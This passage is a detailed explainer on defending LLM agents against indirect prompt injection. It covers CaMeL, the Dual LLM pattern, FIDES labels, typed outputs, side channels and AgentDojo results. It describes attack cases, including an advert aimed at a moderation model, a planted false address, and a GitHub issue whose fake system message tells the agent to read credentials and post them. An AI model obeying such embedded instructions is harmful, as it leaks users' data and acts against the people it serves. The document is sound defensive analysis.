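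But Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. Three months is a short period for a trend, and the percentage doesn't show whether the starting number was large. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found live injections on public websites.

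A less reassuring report came on 3 March from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises the report, which documented 22 techniques for building injections and described active abuse. In one case, an advertisement contained text meant to make a company's AI moderation system approve it. Unit 42 called this the first observed case of its kind. The attack did not involve the company's data, so a defence against leaks alone would not have been relevant.

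These searches count attempts. An agent that could carry out the injected instructions may never have read the page, and the page holds no record of whether one did. A search for known patterns also favours crude attacks, since it finds phrasings that researchers already recognise. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injections, and a well-made injection on a public page could also escape a pattern search. More importantly, Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes, internal documents or support chats. An attacker who wanted a particular company's data would have more reason to send an email, as Ravia's team did, than to put up a web page and hope that the right agent read it.

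## CaMeL: a plan fixed before untrusted text is read

A filter has to recognise an injection to stop it, and Microsoft's classifier didn't recognise the EchoLeak email. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", limits the consequences of an injection without having to recognise it. Its designers assumed that hostile text will reach a language model and that the model may obey it, and they built the rest of the system around that assumption. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The design grew out of a 2023 blog post.

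### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but it never reads text that an outsider might have written. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools, and Willison assumed it could "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tool calls and moves data between the two models.

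Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only that name. It then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, so the controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the response as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, the summary may be bad, but the quarantined model has no tool for deleting email.

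The protection disappears if the quarantined model's text reaches the privileged model, because the text may carry the injection. Willison allowed one exception, for output that ordinary code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake in how the controller passes text around can undo the protection. It also can't protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request.

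CaMeL's designers found another gap in the pattern, which Willison (2025) accepted as a flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it, all without reading the notes. No injection can change those steps. But the quarantined model extracts the name and address, and if text in the notes leads it to return the attacker's address as Bob's, the assistant will send the attacker the document while still following its plan.

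So an attack can succeed through the data even when the plan has control-flow integrity. The false address works the same way as the file name "(SYSX)BILL" did at Tymshare. CaMeL addresses this by recording where every value came from.

### A program in place of a conversation

CaMeL's planner model has the role of Willison's privileged model, but it writes a whole program before any tool runs. It writes the program from the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, in a restricted form of Python. The designers chose Python because language models already write it well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this approach "code-then-execute". It is related to their two-call plan for sending John Doe the day's schedule, but is more flexible.

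CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which parses the code into a tree and works through it piece by piece, so the system can intervene at every operation. Restrictions on the language keep the programs easy to follow. For example, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension built on CaMeL's published code, notes that the language excludes arbitrary "while" loops and uncontrolled "break" statements, which leave a loop early.

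Unlike a simple list of calls, a program can contain conditions and loops. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that control-flow integrity then means untrusted data can affect which planned branch runs but can't add a branch. Suppose the user asks the agent to tell the boss about an invoice if it is over $500 and to file it otherwise. The planner writes both branches, and the invoice amount determines which one runs. A dishonest supplier can therefore choose whether the agent messages the boss or files the invoice, but can't add a payment.

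This guarantee protects less when the program lets untrusted text choose among more actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that the file's text could select any of them. Every branch was in the plan, so the program satisfied the definition of control-flow integrity, but with the policy checks turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could still use the tools.

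When the program has to interpret outside text, it calls the quarantined model like a function. The call includes the text, a question and the type of answer required, such as an email address, and the interpreter rejects any answer that doesn't fit the type. This limits what an attacker can pass through. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but a free-text summary can carry almost anything. If the type is an email address, an attacker can't return a paragraph of instructions but can still return their own address, because it fits the type.

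The planner writes programs without seeing the data, so they sometimes fail when run. CaMeL then sends the error to the planner, which writes a new program. The error message could contain untrusted text, so CaMeL censors it first. Garby and colleagues consider this a weak point, because the retry loop sits outside the interpreter that tracks data flow, and each attempt starts with an empty record even though it depends on the previous attempt. A program that fails halfway may also have already sent an email, which the next version may send again.

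Splitting the work between two models also helps privacy. Reading an address out of an email is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model can do it, perhaps on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner model then receives the user's request but not the mailbox contents.

### Tags and policies

Every value in a running program has a capability tag, which Nikolaou and colleagues describe as having two parts. "Sources" records where the value came from, which determines whether to trust it, and "Readers" records who may see it. These are the finer integrity and confidentiality labels described earlier.

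Parts of a single piece of data can have different tags. For example, the user and the invited guests may read a calendar event, but its description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it. This information isn't available when the planner writes the program, so the interpreter attaches the tags as the data arrives.

The interpreter also records which variables each value came from, so a check on one argument can consider all the data used to produce it. This makes CaMeL much more precise than the basic labelling scheme for an agent loop, because most of the agent's work becomes ordinary Python assignments. Only the quarantined model's answers require the assumption that any part of the input may have influenced the output.

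Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. In the Banking suite, for example, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from a trusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of an email rule against sending anything derived from private data to anyone not allowed to read that data. Read-only calls, such as fetching the latest email, usually need no restriction.

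A program's conditions can also leak private data. Garby and colleagues consider a program that emails an outsider the word "rich" if the user's bank balance exceeds some threshold. The word itself contains no private data, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL applies the tag on the balance to everything inside the condition and refuses to send the email.

No language model takes part in these checks, and Willison considers this CaMeL's main attraction. An attacker can get past a classifier that catches 99% of injections by trying until one gets through. He called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. The guarantees cover only what the policies cover, so the choice of policies matters as much as the system that enforces them.

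### Bob's address, line by line

Willison works through a request to look up Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him of the next day's meeting. Slightly simplified, the planner's program looks like this:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm("What is Bob's address?", message, EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting")
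```

The first line fetches the email. The tool's policy always allows this call, and the interpreter tags the result as coming from the mailbox and the sender. By analogy with the calendar event, the result's readers are the user and the other people on the email.

The second line gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return a string in the form of an email address (the type `EmailStr`). If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, the quarantined model can't carry it out, and if the model returned the instruction itself, the type check would reject it. Any address the model returns inherits the email's tags, because the email's text could have determined that address.

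The third line combines that address with a subject and body that the planner wrote from the user's words. The tags just before the call are as follows.

| Value | Sources | Trusted? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `message` | The mailbox and the email's sender | No | The user and the others on the email |
| `address` | `message`, through the quarantined model | No | The same people |
| Subject and body | The user's request, through the planner | Yes | Anyone |

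The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. The reminder's body passes because it contains nothing private, but the recipient's address came from an untrusted email. The interpreter therefore sends the reminder automatically only if the user has put that address on a list of known addresses. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve the email.

The interpreter treats the address the same way whether the email was honest or hostile. If a colleague wrote "Bob's new address is ..." and it really is Bob's, the address still fails the test, because the tag records only where it came from, not whether it is correct. If an attacker wrote the email, the user is asked to approve the attacker's address and has to notice the problem. CaMeL has reduced a possible takeover of the mailbox to a decision about one address, which is a large improvement but still depends on the user's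 judgement.

If the user types Bob's address, its source is the user, so the reminder goes out. If the user wants to send Bob a private document, the document's Readers tag matters too. An attacker's address is not among the permitted readers, so the call would fail even under a policy without a rule about trusted recipients. But Bob may not be among them either, since the user is sharing the document with him for the first time. In that case the user has to approve the disclosure, a step security researchers call declassification.

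CaMeL makes its decision only at the third line, after the first two have run. That is harmless here, but in a longer program the earlier steps may already have changed something. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension therefore checks the program before it starts. In a very similar plan for a workplace chat, it can detect from the code alone that Bob's address will come from the quarantined model, and it sends the program back to the planner before any tool runs.

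### 77% against 84%

CaMeL's best-known result is that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that these figures measure utility under attack with OpenAI's o3, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Tallam and Miller (2025) cited an earlier figure of 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

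Other models lost far more than seven points with CaMeL. *Indirect Prompt Injections* lists CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks solved without an attack and 54.5% with one. In that paper's own runs, an undefended GPT-4o agent solved 83.0% without an attack and 50.0% with one. The two sets of runs aren't a controlled comparison, but they suggest that CaMeL lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 30 points without an attack and raised it by a few points under attack.

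*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives CaMeL's published results by suite for two more models:

| Suite | Injected cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | o4-mini-high, utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Workspace | 574 | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 105 | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 140 | 1.4% | 74.3% |

The utility figures appear to come from runs under attack, although the paper describes utility as the share of user tasks completed. The Travel suite has 20 user tasks, so a single success would be 5%, whereas 1.4% matches 2 of the 140 injected cases. Weighted by the number of cases, average utility is about 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76% for o4-mini-high. Both models used the same defence, so the 73-point gap on Travel must come from how well each model worked within it. Writing a correct program for unseen data is harder than calling tools one at a time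 and looking at the results. These models date from 2025 or earlier and are well out of date, and newer models may find it easier.

The table's source lists no successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 963 on o4-mini-high. Garby and colleagues describe two successful injections in the original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following a document whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's designers place this outside their threat model, since the user had told the agent to do what the document said. The other was arguably a false positive, because the agent only quoted hotel reviews that included the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's string-matching test counted the quotation as a success.

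The near-zero attack rate is weaker evidence for the policies than it may seem. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 injected cases in the Banking suite, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that a program for the user's task would never contain, so the fixed plan should stop it regardless of the policies. In the other 47, the plan's own calls could be enough for the attack. Even there, with the policy checks turned off, CaMeL resisted 141 of 141 attempts with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. This is probably because AgentDojo's standard attack tells an agent to carry out a new task, while the way to attack CaMeL is to supply a false value for a step it already plans to take, and a benchmark with few attacks of that second kind hardly tests the tags.

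The policies clearly reduce utility. In the same reruns without attacks, CaMeL completed 67% of Banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when the policy checks were off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on. Comparisons of CaMeL's results across papers therefore need to account for which setting each paper used. Results from later tests also vary widely for other reasons. For example, in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of the released code stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack.

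CaMeL also uses more computation. Narisetty and colleagues report 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, though these ratios don't convert directly into delay or cost. Tallam and Miller estimate that a job in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds, too long for a customer-service chat. They suggest storing the plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary parsers where the data has a fixed format. They say the two changes together cut token use and delay by up to half in internal tests, but give no details of those tests.

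Two of CaMeL's designers, Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, also created AgentDojo. This is a reason to want tests on other tasks, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that earlier defences with good results against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones.

### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's designers discuss in their paper whether they have solved prompt injection, and their answer, which Willison quotes, begins with "No". Two of the limits they list are that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that users who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

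Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something, which is manageable for four small simulated settings. A large organisation may have hundreds of APIs, and Tallam and Miller expect its policies to become inconsistent, repetitive and impossible to review as a whole. They recommend a declarative policy language such as Rego, in which a common rule like "share only within the company" can be written once and reused. This would make the rules easier to audit, but people would still have to decide what the rules should be, which worries Willison. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's cloud permissions system, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such things.

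CaMeL's policies determine when the user is asked for approval. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, without any injections. It completed 49. In another 22, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. The policies blocked most or all of the remaining 26, mainly in the Slack and Banking suites. In real use, each blocked task would probably lead to at least one approval request, so a user with these policies would face one in roughly a quarter of tasks even without an attack.

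Willison warned about reflexive approval in his 2023 post, before CaMeL existed. He later added that even careful people make mistakes, citing Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Tallam and Miller respond by proposing three risk levels. Actions that only read public or openly shared internal data would need just a basic check. Changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, would need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted. Irreversible or externally visible actions would keep CaMeL's full checks and also need multi-factor approval. This would remove some pointless requests, but sending email is in the strictest level, so Bob's reminder would become more of a nuisance. Emails and payments are also the calls that CaMeL blocks most often for good reason. The evidence they cite for the scheme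 comes from access control in cloud systems, not from tests with CaMeL.

A better approach may be to make each request more informative. An ordinary agent can only ask whether to send an email to a certain address. CaMeL has the tags, so it could add that the address came from a particular sender's message and that the user has never written to that address. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. CaMeL's tags and interpreter don't provide these, so a company selling a CaMeL-style assistant would have to develop them.

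### Leaks around the tags

A side channel reveals private data without passing it as an argument. In Tallam and Miller's simplest example, a program fetches a harmless web page as many times as some secret number, and whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests. If an error stops a program when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who can tell whether the next step happened learns one bit about that value. The time a step takes can also reveal private data.

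According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side-channel attacks on their own system, one through indirect dependencies and one through errors that an attacker triggers. They also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

How serious this is depends on the program. An attacker can't insert a loop that counts out a secret, because only the planner writes code and it never reads the attacker's text. The user's own request has to produce a program that can leak the secret, and the attacker has to be able to observe the result. A side channel is therefore much less convenient than EchoLeak's image address, which could carry whole passages of text. However, Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the retry loop to repeat a one-bit leak until the whole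 secret is out. They also found gaps in how the interpreter passes tags along, and CaMeL came with no proof that its tracking is complete.

Tallam and Miller propose several repairs. The interpreter could apply its strictest rules whenever the length of a loop depends on private data, and then block any call that changes something or ask the user first. It could cap the number of repetitions or combine them into one request. Tools could return errors as ordinary values so that the program continues even when a call fails. Tallam and Miller report no tests of these repairs, and the first would require still more approvals from the user.

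A hostile document can cause harm without leaking any data. It can lead the quarantined model to write a false summary, which CaMeL will display because its designers explicitly excluded attacks whose only effect is text. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a line that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the summary repeats the line, an employee may forward the file even though the agent couldn't. They suggest a final check of everything the agent writes, and another check of the user's request in case the user has pasted in something hostile. Both checks may be useful, but they would have to recognise suspicious text. CaMeL was designed to avoid relying on that kind of uncertain defence, and its guarantees don't extend to these checks.

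### Tasks that need the data first

Narisetty and colleagues regard requests where untrusted text has to drive an action as the deepest open problem for CaMeL and similar designs. Their example is "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar". CaMeL can write a program for this, in which the quarantined model determines whether the email is a meeting request and extracts the date and title, and one branch creates the event. The policy is harder to set, because every detail of the event comes from an outsider. Either the policy allows strangers to put events in the user's calendar, or the user has to approve each one. Many people would let strangers add events, since a false one is easy to delete, but would want to approve each payment.

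The to-do list from earlier is harder, because its items might call for an email, a booking or a bank transfer. The planner could write a branch for every tool, as it did in Garby and colleagues' test, but the list's contents would then determine which tools run. It could instead pass each item to a second planner as a new request, but that planner would treat text that outsiders may have written as the user's own words. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with agents that delegate to one another. Although each agent ran CaMeL, an injection that was only data to the first agent became part of the second agent's instructions.

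Even when a task is predictable, the format of a tool's results must be known in advance for the planner to write code that handles them. This is a reasonable requirement for a calendar with fixed fields, but much less so for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, where the next window could be almost anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to such agents and found that the planner accounted for most of the tokens, because its plans had to be long to cover every possibility.

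CaMeL is limited to programs written in advance because it keeps the planner away from all untrusted data for the whole task. Microsoft's FIDES relaxes this limit by letting the planner work step by step and using labels to restrict what it may do after reading untrusted data.

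## FIDES: labels that restrict what an agent may do next

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2025, keeps the standard agent loop, so its planner model can read the result of one tool call before choosing the next. The planner may read untrusted text at any point, but once it does, ordinary code restricts which tools it can use.

Like CaMeL, FIDES labels individual values, but it also labels the conversation itself, because everything in the conversation can influence the planner's next choice.

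### The context label and two policies

The label on the conversation, called the context label, starts at (T, L), meaning trusted and public. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally have that label. Each message that enters the conversation then changes the context label to a join:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the message

A join never produces a less restrictive label, so the context label can rise but not fall. The four possible pairs form a diamond, with (T, L) at the bottom and (U, H), untrusted and secret, at the top. Between them are (U, L) and (T, H), neither of which is more restrictive than the other. An agent that reads a public web page, (U, L), and an internal salary table, (T, H), in either order ends up with a context label of (U, H).

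When the planner requests a tool call, the call takes the label of the context in which the model chose it, and each argument has a label of its own. Before running the call, FIDES compares these labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- **Consequential actions.** A call that changes something outside the agent needs a trusted context and trusted arguments. The join of the call's label and all its arguments' labels must therefore have T as its integrity part.
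- **Confidentiality.** Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of recipients, FIDES requires R ⊆ S.

Used alone, the confidentiality policy doesn't prevent an injection from taking over the agent, but it limits the damage because the agent can send data only to people who could already read it. The policy on consequential actions, used alone, lets the agent disclose private data when the decision to do so came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. Security researchers call this robust declassification. It would let a user send Bob a private document for the first time without separate approval, provided the user had named Bob and the planner had read nothing untrusted. A developer can also require both policies.

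Microsoft gives an example of the confidentiality policy in which nobody attacks anyone. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to have them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes may draw on either, so the permitted readers are

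{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out automatically. The same arithmetic has a less welcome result. Priya isn't in the set {Alex} either, so the agent also has to ask before it replies to her about her own figures.

### Hiding data in variables

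If every tool result went straight into the conversation, these policies would soon block most useful work, including the schedule email from earlier. FIDES therefore borrows variables from the Dual LLM pattern, but uses them selectively. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code checks each field. If a field's label would raise the context label, FIDES stores the field and gives the planner a variable name instead. The planner can read everything else. For example, if the mail server has authenticated the senders' addresses, the planner can read those addresses but not the subjects or bodies.

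The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading its value. FIDES substitutes the stored value, with its label, just before the policy check. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague as a Slack message. The planner requests the emails, receives variable names, and calls the Slack tool with those variables as the message text. The decision to send the message is trusted even though the text isn't, so a policy that checks only the decision and the recipient allows the call.

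If the user wants a summary, the planner can have a quarantined model write one, and FIDES stores it in another variable. As in CaMeL, a hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example by causing the model to return an empty one.

The FIDES planner's remaining option is to open a variable and read it, which CaMeL's planner cannot do. The content enters the conversation and the context label rises accordingly. The planner can then make decisions that depend on the content, but it can no longer use tools that need a trusted context. In the earlier to-do list task, the agent can read the list and work out what each item requires, but it needs approval for any item that involves a consequential action.

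### How much a typed answer can carry

Some decisions need only a small piece of information. "Read my emails and, if one asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" depends on a single yes-or-no question. In FIDES, the agent can do this task in five calls:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and their text goes into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and requires a yes-or-no answer.
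3. It opens that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which go into another variable.
5. It creates the calendar event from that variable.

The answer in the third step came from untrusted text, so under the basic rule it would make the context untrusted and FIDES would block the fifth step. Costa and colleagues avoid this by adding a type to each label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry, with yes-or-no values lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A yes-or-no answer taken from public but untrusted emails has the label ((U, L), bool). The calendar tool's policy can allow untrusted influence of type bool and still block untrusted free text.

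A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. That choice carries at most about 1.6 bits, which is too few to hold an instruction. An attacker can still make the model select "forward an email", so the potential harm depends on which actions the developer has put on the list.

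*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents three agents built around this idea. Free text stays in variables, and the quarantined model can pass the planner only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed set of options. It can combine several of these in one record, but the length of any list is capped so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

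The shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for relevance. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model reduces an email thread to a list of proposed time slots.

In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. Another model uses these and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans. A judge then reads the original report and returns only the number of the best plan.

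| Agent | Model | Success without defence | Success with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The types didn't reduce performance where the useful content of the text fit into scores or time slots. Bug reports fit less well, and the defended agent made about a third fewer successful fixes. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because Jacob and colleagues used one fixed injection per agent and designed the agents so that no such text could reach the planner. An attacker could instead supply false values of the right type, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their threat model. For example, enough fake reviews would move the median, and a misleading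 bug report could send the agent to the wrong file.

The two designs also treat a typed answer differently after the planner reads it. Jacob and colleagues consider a number safe because it can't contain a command. FIDES keeps the untrusted label and applies each tool's policy, so a developer could accept one untrusted bit for a calendar event but refuse it for a payment. FIDES's approach is more careful, but Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them. Most of the evidence that typed answers work in practice therefore comes from Jacob and colleagues' three agents.

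### Explicit secrecy

According to Costa and colleagues, this kind of tracking can guarantee a property called explicit secrecy for private data. Any part of a run, with its steps treated as fixed, has some combined effect g on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, contain the same public information but possibly different secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also contain the same public information. If the same steps ran on different secrets, an outsider who sees only public data would notice no difference. The formal argument treats the language model as deterministic.

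The definition of explicit secrecy holds the agent's steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which steps the agent takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a certain restaurant only if their bank balance is above $1,000. The booking doesn't mention the balance, but a restaurant owner who knew about the condition would learn that the user has more than $1,000. The definition also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network packets.

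Noninterference, a stronger property, would rule out leaks through the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something private. Other practical systems have made the same compromise, including TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that such leaks can reveal quite a lot. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about a person and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete some entries, from which the outsider can infer that those are true. The agent has written nothing private, so a check on its output would find no problem. On a real agent connected to Gmail and Notion, the attack leaked 34.7% of the private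 items past an existing defence that relies on a model's judgement.

Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, reduced this to zero by running a check outside the agent's conversation on every change to a shared page. However, the check still uses a language model to compare the proposed change with the protected records, so it lacks the certainty of a comparison between labels.

### What the AgentDojo tests measured

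AgentDojo doesn't supply security labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it also guarantees that no attack in the benchmark comes from a source labelled as trusted. A company deploying an agent can't label data this way because it doesn't know which types of data future attacks will use.

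Without policy checks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o allowed 152 successful injections and FIDES allowed 21. Injections can still succeed when data is hidden, because the planner can open a variable and follow what it reads. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection. In some Slack cases, for example, AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a tool, even if the policy then blocks the call.

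The policy in these tests was weaker than the one Costa and colleagues define in theory. For payments, password changes and similar actions, it checked only whether the decision to call the tool came from a trusted context, not the labels on the arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill and an attacker had changed the account number on it, the planner could pass the false number along in a variable and the check would allow the payment. CaMeL's policy for passwords requires the new password to come from a trusted source. As with CaMeL, AgentDojo's standard attack hardly tests this weakness, so the lack of successful attacks is mainly evidence that outside text couldn't redirect the planner.

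The published utility figures compare several different settings. This table gives the average across the four suites, with equal weight for each suite:

| Setting | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner, policy checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, and with o1 it completed 16 points more. Compared with an ordinary agent with no policies, it completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1. With the policies off, its variables and extra tools reduced task completion by 6.3% with o1 and 23.7% with GPT-4o. The loss was larger with GPT-4o because it often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined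 model when it should have. Both models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that FIDES reduces task completion less with better models.

Better models can't recover all of the loss, because some tasks depend on what the agent finds in the data. These make up about 44% of tasks in Banking and 43% in Slack, compared with 5% in Workspace and 10% in Travel. In many Banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the resulting payment, as Costa and colleagues intended.

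Some recorded successes were lucky. In one Banking task, the user wants a new password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The planner, which could see the amounts but not the untrusted descriptions, decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. This violated no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as complete.

### An issue-triage agent

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read issues, post comments, read files to quote the source code, and write files to correct obvious typos. A stranger files an issue that looks like a normal bug report but ends with a fake system message containing instructions to read a credentials file and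 post its contents as a comment.

In the example's configuration, the issue enters the main model's conversation as plain text with an untrusted label. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, the run goes as follows:

| Call | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read the credentials file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
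| Post a comment | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because comments accept only public context |
| Write a file, if the stranger had asked for this instead | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because writing refuses untrusted context |

The developer can choose whether a blocked call fails or prompts the user for approval. The example uses approval, so a user who clicks carelessly could still release the credentials.

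The configuration in the post restricts comments only by confidentiality, although the post's introduction states that FIDES refuses to post comments while any untrusted content is in the conversation. File writing is the only action the configuration blocks when the context is untrusted. A stranger's issue could therefore still lead the agent to use the maintainer's account to post a comment that contains no private data, such as false advice or a link to a malicious download. A stricter setting would prevent that, but would require approval for every comment because the agent always reads an issue before commenting.

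The labels also interfere with the agent's ordinary work. Every file it reads counts as private, even in a public repository, so it can't quote source code in a comment without approval. It also needs approval to correct a typo that somebody reports, because the report is untrusted. Labelling each file separately would solve the first problem. The second is harder, because the agent really would be changing code in response to a stranger's text.

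By default, the framework is stricter than in this example. It puts untrusted results into variables, and a quarantined model summarises them, so the main model never receives the stranger's instructions. This requires an extra model call, and the agent has to work from summaries.

Microsoft lists several limits of the release. The most serious is that a source with no label counts as trusted and public. If a developer adds a web-search tool and forgets to label it, the agent can read a hostile page and then write files without triggering any check. Treating unlabelled sources as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft asked developers whether they would accept the extra interruptions. Approval requests also don't explain the full labels behind a decision, and the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time.

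### Labels from GitHub's server

An agent can check labels only if its tools provide them. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add them to the GitHub MCP server as an optional feature. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for these labels. It keeps a context label, updates it after each tool result and checks policies for selected tools.

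A policy that uses both labels would have stopped Invariant Labs' GitHub attack at its last step, and it doesn't interrupt an agent that works only with public repositories or only with private ones. But each repository gets a single label, so if an employee copies a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, the customer's text becomes trusted. Copilot CLI's support also doesn't yet cover every tool, or any MCP server other than GitHub's.

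For other servers, Microsoft released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. A developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy. That is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. It takes less work to rely on the descriptions that MCP servers can already attach to their tools. For instance, the agent could freely call a read-only tool that doesn't contact the outside world, but ask for approval before using one marked as destructive. This approach depends on whoever wrote the descriptions being reliable.

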